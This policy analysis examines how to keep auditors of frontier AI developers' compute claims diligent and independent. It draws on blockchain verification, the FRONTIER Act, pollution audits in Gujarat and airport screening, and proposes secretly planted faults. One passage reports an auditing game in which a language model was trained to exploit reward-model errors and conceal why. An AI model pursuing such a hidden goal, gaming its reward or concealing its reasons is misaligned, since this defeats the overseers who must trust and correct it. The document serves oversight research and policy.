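| | Verifier on a blockchain | Auditor of an AI developer | Effect on the verifier's dilemma |
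|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous accounts | Named firms and people | Eases it |
| Penalties | Deposits that a program takes automatically | Contracts, licences and courts | Eases it, but only if somebody discovers the failure |
| Referee | The network, which re-runs one step | None | Worsens it |
| Data | Public | Secret | Worsens it |
| Tasks | Thousands of small ones | A few huge ones | Worsens it |
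| Stakes | Money | Money, reputation and national security | The auditor has more to lose, but the developer has more to gain |
| Entry | Open to anyone | A handful of qualified firms | Reduces free-riding, but makes a bad firm hard to replace |

Sybil identities matter little here because an auditor is a named firm that its client can sue for negligence and a regulator can bar. The client also pays that firm a single fee, so the firm gains nothing by registering under ten names. A milder version of the problem remains. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, point out that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. If two auditors hired the same subcontractor, their two signatures would represent only one check.

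Suing a careless auditor is much slower than taking a deposit, and somebody has to discover the mistake first. An auditing firm may stand to lose future business worth more than any deposit a stranger would put down, but it can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less capital than developers, and may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow best practice. This could attract more firms, but broader protection would also leave careless firms with less to lose.

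Secrecy makes an auditor's mistakes harder to discover. On a blockchain, anyone who doubts a result can repeat the computation and dispute it, but an AI developer shows its weights and data only to the auditor, so nobody else can tell whether the auditor's report is right.

The small number of audits is also a problem for planted faults. Suppose six developers each receive two audit reports a year. If one report in 1,000 contained a planted fault, which is TrueBit's rate for tasks, a fault would appear about once every 83 years. The faults would therefore have to be inside each audit, among the many training segments or customer requests it covers.

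Few firms are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees. Having few checkers is an advantage in Mamageishvili and Felten's model, but a regulator may hesitate to bar a firm when few others could replace it. Each firm also depends heavily on a few clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor paid equally by six AI developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

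### Laziness and capture

A lazy auditor doesn't do the work, while a captured auditor may do all of it but leave out or soften what it found to keep the client. Both may deliver the same favourable report.

A fixed fee encourages laziness because it pays for the report whether or not the auditor did the work. In the earlier example of a $100 million training run, re-running 30 of the 1,000 segments costs about $3 million. If the fee is $4 million, the auditor keeps $1 million after doing the re-runs, or all $4 million if it skips them. If the developer was honest, the auditor can truthfully report that the claim was correct either way.

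The threat of a lawsuit makes re-runs worthwhile for an audit firm only if false claims are common or likely to be discovered. Suppose a firm would lose $50 million in damages and future business if someone discovered that it had approved a false claim, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Assuming the re-runs would expose any false claim, skipping them costs the firm $10 million on average when a claim is false. Skipping saves $3 million every time, so the firm makes more money by skipping if fewer than 30% of claims are false. Professional pride and internal procedures may still lead it to do the re-runs.

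*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models this problem for AI auditors. The simulation has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which tend to copy their more successful peers. Careful auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing. Careful auditors detect unsafe development 60% of the time, and careless ones never do. Companies can see how careful their auditor is before they decide whether to develop safely.

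Bova compared two ways for a government to spend 1.2 units per audited company:

- **A bounty for each unsafe company the auditor catches.** Companies behave safely when they face a careful auditor, so that auditor pays for its tools and catches nobody. Auditors stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.
- **A regular payment that the government takes back if the auditor missed something.** A careful auditor deters unsafe behaviour and keeps the payment, which leaves it 0.2 units ahead. A careless one lets unsafe companies through and loses the payment. Many auditors then choose to be careful.

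The bounty fails because of the verifier's dilemma. Taking back payments when an auditor misses something works better, but the government has to find out what was missed, which in Bova's model requires it to monitor AI incidents. A developer could understate its training compute for years without causing any incident. The scheme also depends on companies misbehaving when their auditor is careless. If they are always safe, a careless auditor keeps 1.2 units and a careful one only 0.2. Planted faults could address this, because whoever planted them knows what the auditor should have found and doesn't have to wait for a real failure.

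Planted errors work much less well against a captured auditor than against a lazy one. If a regulator secretly alters a few of the records that reach the auditor, a lazy auditor will miss the alterations. A captured auditor that does the work will find them, along with any real errors, and would fail the test if it hid everything. But it can ask the developer informally about each discrepancy. The developer knows which errors are its own, so the auditor can report the planted ones and stay silent about the others.

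A developer can capture an auditor without bribing them or even discussing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may favour their clients without realising it. An auditor may also be lenient with a developer to keep access to its future models. Planted faults can't reveal that an auditor has agreed to examine only the developer's best-documented training run, because the auditor may check that run perfectly.

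### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The main US proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private firms that a government licenses to assess AI developers. Supporters argue that these firms understand AI better than a government agency would and can update their methods faster. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the firms that certify them. A firm known for strictness could then lose business to a more lenient one.

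The most important of these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees the same day. OpenAI supports it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. The states have also taken up the idea:

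- Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five approved organisations, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.
- California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield against some lawsuits, failed this session.

The FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment.

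The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains several protections against capture. It forbids large developers from making any payment for the annual audit depend on its results. A licensed organisation would have to send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the final report before the government saw it. But the developer would still choose whom to hire next time. The payment rule would probably also stop a developer from paying its annual auditor a bonus for each planted fault the auditor finds, since finding one is a result of the audit. Someone else would have to fund such bonuses.

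AI Frontiers instead proposes mandatory liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. The Institute for Law and AI argues that insurers also gain by monitoring customers after selling a policy, as car insurers do with devices that record how people drive. If the insurer hired the auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer.

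Insurance also has weaknesses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't see whether the safeguards their customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Insurers would also have little interest in many compute claims, because understating training compute may break the law but doesn't cause damage that an insurer has to pay for. An auditor working for an insurer can still collect its fee without doing the work, so this arrangement reduces the risk of capture more than the risk of laziness.

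Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and payments from business customers. They found little evidence about which works best and didn't recommend one, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

### When cheating is worth more than any fine

In the rollup game, a solver breaks even on cheating when the chance of being caught is *U* / (*R* + *U*), where *U* is the gain from an undetected false claim and *R* the penalty for a detected one. A developer's *U* can be very large.

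The FRONTIER Act would set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day for most violations. Suppose a false compute claim counts as one continuing violation and stands for 180 days, roughly the longest interval the bill allows between two assessments of a very large developer. The fine is then at most $180 million. If the false claim lets the developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 billion, cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is above

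$10 billion / ($0.18 billion + $10 billion) = 98.2%.

An auditor catches a false claim only if it does the work, the work exposes the cheat, and the auditor reports it. The developer's chance of being caught is the product of the three probabilities. The table uses a 96% chance that the re-runs expose the cheat, which is the chance when a developer has faked a tenth of its segments and the auditor re-runs 30 of them. The last column gives the penalty that would cancel out the $10 billion gain.

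| Does the work | Exposes the cheat | Reports it | Overall chance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 90% | 43% | $13.1 billion |
| 100% | 96% | 90% | 86% | $1.6 billion |
| 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% | $0.4 billion |

If planted faults made a lazy auditor fully diligent, the auditor would move from the first row to the second, and the penalty needed would fall by almost 90%. To reach the third row, the auditor would also have to be independent. Even then, the maximum fine in this example would be less than half the penalty needed. If the developer had faked only one of the 1,000 segments, the re-runs would have a 3% chance of exposing it, and the penalty would have to exceed $300 billion.

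The formula also assumes that a developer gains nothing from a false claim once the auditor catches it. That is true of a rollup, where a successful challenge stops the theft. But an AI developer may have used or sold the model for months before the auditor reports. If the developer can keep more than $180 million (1.8%) of the $10 billion, cheating is profitable even if the auditor catches every false claim.

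Besides fines, a developer could lose customers or government contracts. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a false compute figure wouldn't be enough by itself. Violating a suspension order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

Money matters even less when the cheat is a government. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that the US and China might want to check, such as that a set of chips runs only inference, or that training follows agreed code and data. A fine won't deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from a hidden training run, so auditors have to discover the run early enough for the other country to respond before the run produces that advantage.

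### How much would current audits reveal about compute?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit provides. The levels differ greatly in what auditors could learn about compute:

| Level | Evidence about compute | Rough cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | The company's own statements about its training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
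| 2 (moderate) | Records of how the company allocated its chips, and samples of its training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Continuous monitoring and detailed compute accounts, which should reveal major undeclared runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, which should reveal even fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

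The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level is designed to catch a company that lies. An auditor at level 2 can't detect undeclared training runs and assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

At these costs, the lower levels could include little re-execution. Re-running one segment of the $100 million run costs $100,000, so even a $600,000 fee would pay for only six segments and leave nothing for the auditors' time. If a developer had faked a tenth of the run, re-running six segments would expose it only 47% of the time.

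The audits that companies have promised may not cover compute at all. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December 2026, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House. Each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine model safety and these controls without checking how much compute a training run used. The commitments are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

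An opinion article from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification organisations, compares their work to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). Such a test can show that a model is dangerous whatever the developer says about it, but it can't confirm how the developer trained it.

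Yet the FRONTIER Act itself depends on a compute claim. It would apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. A developer that understated its largest run could escape the Act, including its requirement to hire an auditor.

### Does anyone test the auditors?

The FRONTIER Act would make the senior person responsible for an assessment sign a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The government could also revoke a verification organisation's licence. Fathom welcomes the power to do this when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", but revoking a licence on those grounds means waiting until somebody notices a real failure. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on the verification organisations' independence from the AI industry, which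 addresses industry influence over verifiers more than lazy checking.

The official summary of the bill doesn't mention testing verifiers with known errors. The new official in charge of licensing would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and could include such a test. Another part of the bill would let developers stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents during the annual audits, for instance to protect trade secrets. A reviewer who later wanted to check whether an auditor had re-run 30 segments might then find no record of the results.

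Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would expose a firm that had missed a real problem. But if the developer was honest, the repeat audit would confirm the first firm's favourable report even if that firm had checked nothing. Zhao and colleagues' theorem about pass-or-fail reports describes the same difficulty. The overseer could avoid it by comparing the numbers each auditor obtained from its re-runs, not only their conclusions.

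Testing auditors in this way is easier for compute claims than for most other parts of a safety audit, because a re-run segment either matches the developer's checkpoint, within the agreed tolerance, or it doesn't. It is harder to say that an auditor got the answer wrong when experts disagree about whether a model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is very difficult to build evaluations of AI systems that measure what assessors want to know.

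Engineers have begun to test the equipment for such checks. Amodo is building a pilot system for re-execution on a rack of NVIDIA chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests could show whether a method works when used properly, but not whether an auditor will bother to use it.

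The White House commitments don't address this either. They cover only each company's internal safety team, its technical controls, a review by its board and the hiring of the auditor. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had checked anything.

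## Do planted faults and re-checks make human inspectors more careful?

No one seems to have published a trial of planted faults in an audit of AI compute claims. Detailed plans for such audits exist, but one of them, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is still a working draft. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of inspection, such as airport security and pollution control. Some of it is about inspectors who check but miss things, and some is about inspectors who skip the check. Only skipping the check is the verifier's dilemma, but planted faults might help with both problems.

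### Why people miss what they rarely see

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated luggage images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

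Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early work suggested that people become more willing to answer "nothing there" when that is nearly always correct. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that people stop concentrating when targets are rare.

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts, which included making people wait before answering, showing them half the display at a time, and using eye trackers to point out areas they had not looked at. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, and the only one that helped was to insert short bursts of frequent targets and tell people afterwards whether they had been right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,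 this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets out, which is closer to how a planted fault would work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student saw 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, they also mixed in 50 more displays, each containing a T. In that version, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

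The improvement was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment with 81 students, four fifths of the planted targets were one letter and a fifth were the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rare one. The smaller rise could have been chance, although the second experiment had found a small benefit for a letter planted that rarely. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, but didn't examine more shapes overall. If the same applies to auditors, planting only altered checkpoints would not make them better at noticing undeclared data.

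The planted displays in the first experiment also raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A forced error in one task per 1,000, as in TrueBit, would hardly change what a person expects to see. TrueBit relies on the size of the jackpot instead. Money has some effect on attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when some targets paid more than others. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the larger effect.

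Planted targets may also be no better than adding a second inspector. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each case.

### False weapons in real luggage

Many airports already plant faults in the everyday work of their security screeners. A system called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows at once whether the weapon was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many planted weapons, and some airports link rewards or penalties to the results.

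*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million inserts that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, with inserts appearing in 2.9% of the images. The study compared the screeners' scores on the inserts with the results of 1,184 covert tests to see whether the scores reflected real ability. In the covert tests, people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags.

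Screeners found 79% of the real items, and those who were better at finding inserts were also better at finding real items. Under the study's statistical model, if a typical screener has a 79% chance of finding a real item, a screener whose insert score is one standard deviation higher has about an 85% chance. But screeners found a larger share of the inserts than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of inserts won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

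The average score also rose over the four years, eventually reaching about 90%. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the inserts. Each type of X-ray machine drew on a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. As the scores bunched near the top, good screeners became harder to tell from poor ones. A reasonably reliable comparison took 93 inserts per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

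Some inserts look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserts and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For instance, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of inserts among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those inside bags.

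This seems to make the test only slightly easier. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Weapons lying at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot, while weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers calculated that without the oddly angled weapons, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

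It is less clear whether the inserts make screeners more careful about real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had better detection than airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. That is encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests as well, because screeners who see weapons only as inserts may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no insert.

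### Do analysts work differently when they know it is a test?

Forensic laboratories regularly test their analysts on samples with known answers, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases, researchers have criticised the tests as too easy, and analysts may behave differently when tested. All of this could make analysts look more accurate than they are in routine work. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests, which analysts can't distinguish from real cases.

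The Houston Forensic Science Center has introduced such tests in six areas, including toxicology and fingerprints. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the center first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that the false cases would look real. A blind case passes through the whole laboratory, so it tests the laboratory's procedures as well as the analyst.

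The case for blind tests rests more on how declared tests work than on a measured difference in error rates. Analysts who know they are being tested can take extra care, so a declared test can't measure their everyday diligence. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to the calibration of an instrument, in that passing doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field, but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. If an AI auditor re-ran a training segment correctly in a declared test, a regulator would know that it could do the work, but not whether it did so in ordinary audits.

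### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

The closest parallel to auditing AI companies is a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

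Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants reported paying an average of about $480, and some said you could get a report for $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. They were both lazy and captured, since a plant that wanted a favourable report had no reason to pay for real measurements.

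Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
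- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare reports with independent measurements in both groups:

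| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) shows that some false reports continued.

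In the second year, 15 firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, as honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when emissions were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they were less than 50% above it.

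### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Reported pollution fell at the reformed plants during the first year, probably because they were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. There was no such jump at the other plants.

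But the bonus can't be the whole explanation. Auditors were already reporting more pollution at the reformed plants in the first year, when inaccuracy carried no stated penalty. The bonus was also too small to cover the cost of the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, but the least accurate auditors received only $350 less than the most accurate. The auditors must have had other reasons to do the work, perhaps fear of being excluded from the better-paid scheme or of losing their licence.

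Re-checks may also help on their own, though the evidence is tentative. Towards the end of the trial, firms that had recently had a reading re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where the client still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised they could be re-checked there too.

Even so, they expected each part to depend on the others. Without re-checks, auditors could simply have kept the higher fee. Without random assignment, a firm known for leniency would still have attracted more clients, weakening the effect of re-checks. The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and by a rough estimate the reduction in pollution was worth $7,300.

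Duflo and colleagues relate their re-checks to an economic theory that closely resembles planted faults. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds monitors responsible for monitoring even when it takes effort and nobody else sees what they observe. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the employer secretly makes a random change and checks whether the monitor reports it. They considered re-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own, so an auditor who hadn't measured it couldn't guess what the college would find ten days later.

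A re-check of an AI audit would have the same advantage only if auditors had to submit the numbers from their re-runs, not just a pass or fail.

### Flaws hidden in AI models

AI researchers have begun to plant flaws for auditors to find, though for a different purpose. In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which one team trained a language model to have a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover it. The goal concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The first team taught the language model to exploit 47 errors in the reward model's scoring and never to admit why. Three of the auditing teams could examine the language model and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth had less access and didn't find it.

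In a similar exercise, researchers sabotaged the code behind machine-learning papers. One change cut the training data from 10,000 examples to 1,000, which made the effect the paper reported disappear. Auditors received a sabotaged version half the time and had to estimate how likely it was that their copy had been sabotaged.

These exercises show how skilled auditors are and how much their success can depend on access, but they don't measure the incentive to look, because the auditors had agreed to search for a flaw and had a good chance of finding one. A team that does well in one of these exercises might still skip the work in its fiftieth routine audit, after finding nothing in the previous 49.

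### What carries over to an auditor who re-runs code?

The laboratory studies of attention matter less for re-execution than for the parts of an audit that people do. A screener judges each bag quickly by eye and can miss a knife while trying hard to find one. An auditor who re-runs a training segment leaves the comparison to a computer, which spots rare errors as reliably as common ones. But someone still has to read the training code, look for prohibited data and decide whether a mismatch came from cheating or a faulty chip, and after hundreds of clean results that person might be too quick to blame the chip.

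Screeners also have less to gain from carelessness. They are usually employees who must look at every bag, so skipping the work saves them effort but no money. In the earlier example of a $100 million training run, an audit firm that skips its re-runs keeps $3 million. The Gujarat auditors faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale, so that trial is better evidence about the verifier's dilemma than the airport data.

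Copying Gujarat's rate of re-checks would be affordable. A second firm would re-run a fifth of the 30 segments in that example, or six, at a cost of about $600,000. An auditor that had invented the results for half of the segments would have a more than 99% chance of being caught, compared with 20% if it had invented the results for only one.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Between 34 and 42 firms audited the plants in the trial each year, whereas only a handful are qualified to audit frontier AI developers. A firm that expects to draw the same developer again soon still has some reason to please it. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it probably would with an AI company. They note that firms in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but think recent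 US history shows this isn't enough without oversight.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their auditors, so re-checks or planted faults would have to work without random assignment. The only evidence from Gujarat that they could do so is the tentative finding about firms that had recently been re-checked.

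## How could planted faults be built into an audit of AI compute claims?

An audit with planted faults could combine the parts described so far. No existing programme works this way, so the design below is only one possibility.

Rahman illustrates the basic idea with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. Ann can't see whether he does it, so she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know what to report. In an AI audit, Ann would be the body that commissions the audit, Bob would be the auditor, and the till would be the developer's record of a training run.

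### One possible scheme

The scheme needs many short segments, because each planted fault uses up a re-run. Suppose a developer divides the $100 million training run from the earlier examples into 10,000 segments instead of 1,000. Re-running one segment then costs $10,000, so the $3 million that paid for 30 segments pays for 300. If the run takes 100 days, the developer finishes a segment about every 14 minutes. The audit could proceed as follows:

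1. At the end of each day, the developer publishes a Merkle root that commits it to the day's 100 segments. The record of a segment contains the starting weights, the data, the training settings and the final weights.
2. The commissioning body picks three of these segments at random. The developer copies their records to a guarded room on its own premises and may delete the other 97. The body checks the copies against the root.
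3. When the run is over, the body goes through the 300 records and alters each with a probability of one in ten. For instance, it replaces some of the data with data from another part of the run. It writes down every change and publishes a hash of the list.
4. The auditor receives the starting weights, data and settings for all 300 segments, but not the final weights. It repeats the training and commits to the weights it gets.
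5. The body hands over the developer's final weights. The auditor compares them with its own and commits to a finding for each segment.
6. The body reveals the list. Mismatches on the list count towards the auditor's score, and any others go to an investigation. The auditor then re-runs the original versions of the altered segments.

The daily draw saves storage. If one copy of the model's full training state takes 14 terabytes, storing all 10,000 copies would take 140 petabytes, while storing one day's copies would take 1.4 petabytes.

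The planted faults can't damage the model because the body alters only copies. Programmers who plant errors in software do risk damaging it, and Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a handbook's warning about "the obvious risk of leaving them there". Altering copies also avoids the wasted work that planting a fault usually causes in Rahman's model, where a worker is told to be idle for a while. Rahman notes that the waste disappears if the worker can instead do something harmless, such as wearing socks of a different colour.

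An auditor that could check its copies against the developer's committed Merkle root would find every altered one in minutes, without rerunning any training. The root can be public, because nobody can test a record against it without the neighbouring hashes, but the body must not release those hashes until step 6.

Hiding the final weights in step 4 tests whether the auditor does the re-runs, as long as the developer doesn't leak the weights. If the developer does leak them, planted faults can still expose an auditor that copies them, because it will submit the developer's answer for the altered segments, where a real re-run would have given a different one. Step 5 then tests whether the auditor reports the mismatches it finds.

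### Who should plant the faults?

| Who plants | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It has the records, so nobody else needs access to its secrets | It can tell the auditor where the faults are, or plant only obvious ones |
| A regulator | It has legal powers and no client to please | It needs scarce experts, and the developer has to trust it with its secrets |
| A separate body with secure access | It can specialise in this work and keep its distance from both sides | Somebody has to fund it, and its staff could leak the list |

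Rahman's analysis gives a reason not to let the developer plant the faults. If the worker also ran the contract and paid the monitor, it could avoid paying by secretly departing from its own instructions, so that the monitor's accurate report would count as wrong. A developer in charge of the planted faults would be tempted to do the same, and also to warn the auditor.

Governments already run such tests on their own inspectors. Rahman cites a unit of the US Government Accountability Office that smuggled nuclear materials across the border to see whether guards would notice. That office is separate from the agencies it tests. A regulator that licenses AI auditors might be less keen to find a bad one, because the finding would reflect on its own licensing decision.

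The independent overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors could plant the faults. They suggest that developers share their most sensitive information on site, with only part of the audit team and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The people who plant the faults could work under the same terms. This seems the best of the three options, although the overseer and the audit firms would have to draw their staff from the same small pool of experts.

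Whoever plants the faults, the developer supplies the records and so will know which segments the body picked, but it must not find out which ones the body altered. This secrecy conflicts with the developer's wish to inspect everything that other people's computers do with its data. A reasonable compromise would let the developer inspect whatever leaves the guarded room, but not what passes between the body's computer and the auditor's computer inside the room.

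### Leaks, obvious fakes and false accusations

Secret tests can leak to the people being tested. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defended it against four mock attacks. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the guards had seen the simulations the day before. Several current and former guards said that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s, though the inspectors found no documents to confirm this. The company that employed the guards had also helped to plan the tests. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the people who plan a test and those who take it, but the Associated Press (2012) later reported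 another leak at Y-12, of the questions for a written test.

A leak would do less damage in the scheme above, because the auditor has to submit weights for every segment. If the auditor got the list, it would know which 30 segments the body had altered, but it would still have to re-run the other 270. The body could also have a computer choose and make the changes, so nobody knows the list until step 6.

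The scheme fails if the developer and the auditor share everything. The developer could then supply the original data as well as the final weights, and the auditor could find the altered segments by comparing the two sets of data. Rahman's contract has the same weakness, since the worker can tell the monitor what its instructions were.

Planted faults can also look artificial, which is a concern in airport screening too. A fault is too obvious if the auditor can spot it without re-running the segment. The body can test for this by running every quick check it can think of on the altered copies, such as looking for unusual dates or odd statistics in the data. Copies altered by swapping in data from elsewhere in the same run should pass most of these checks, because the data is real.

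Confidentiality is easier to protect if everything happens inside the developer's building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the room until all three agree. The paper also notes that a device could deliberately cause a fault to leak one bit of secret information, so the two sides should agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. Planted faults would need their own allowance, or the developer might mistake them for attempts at spying.

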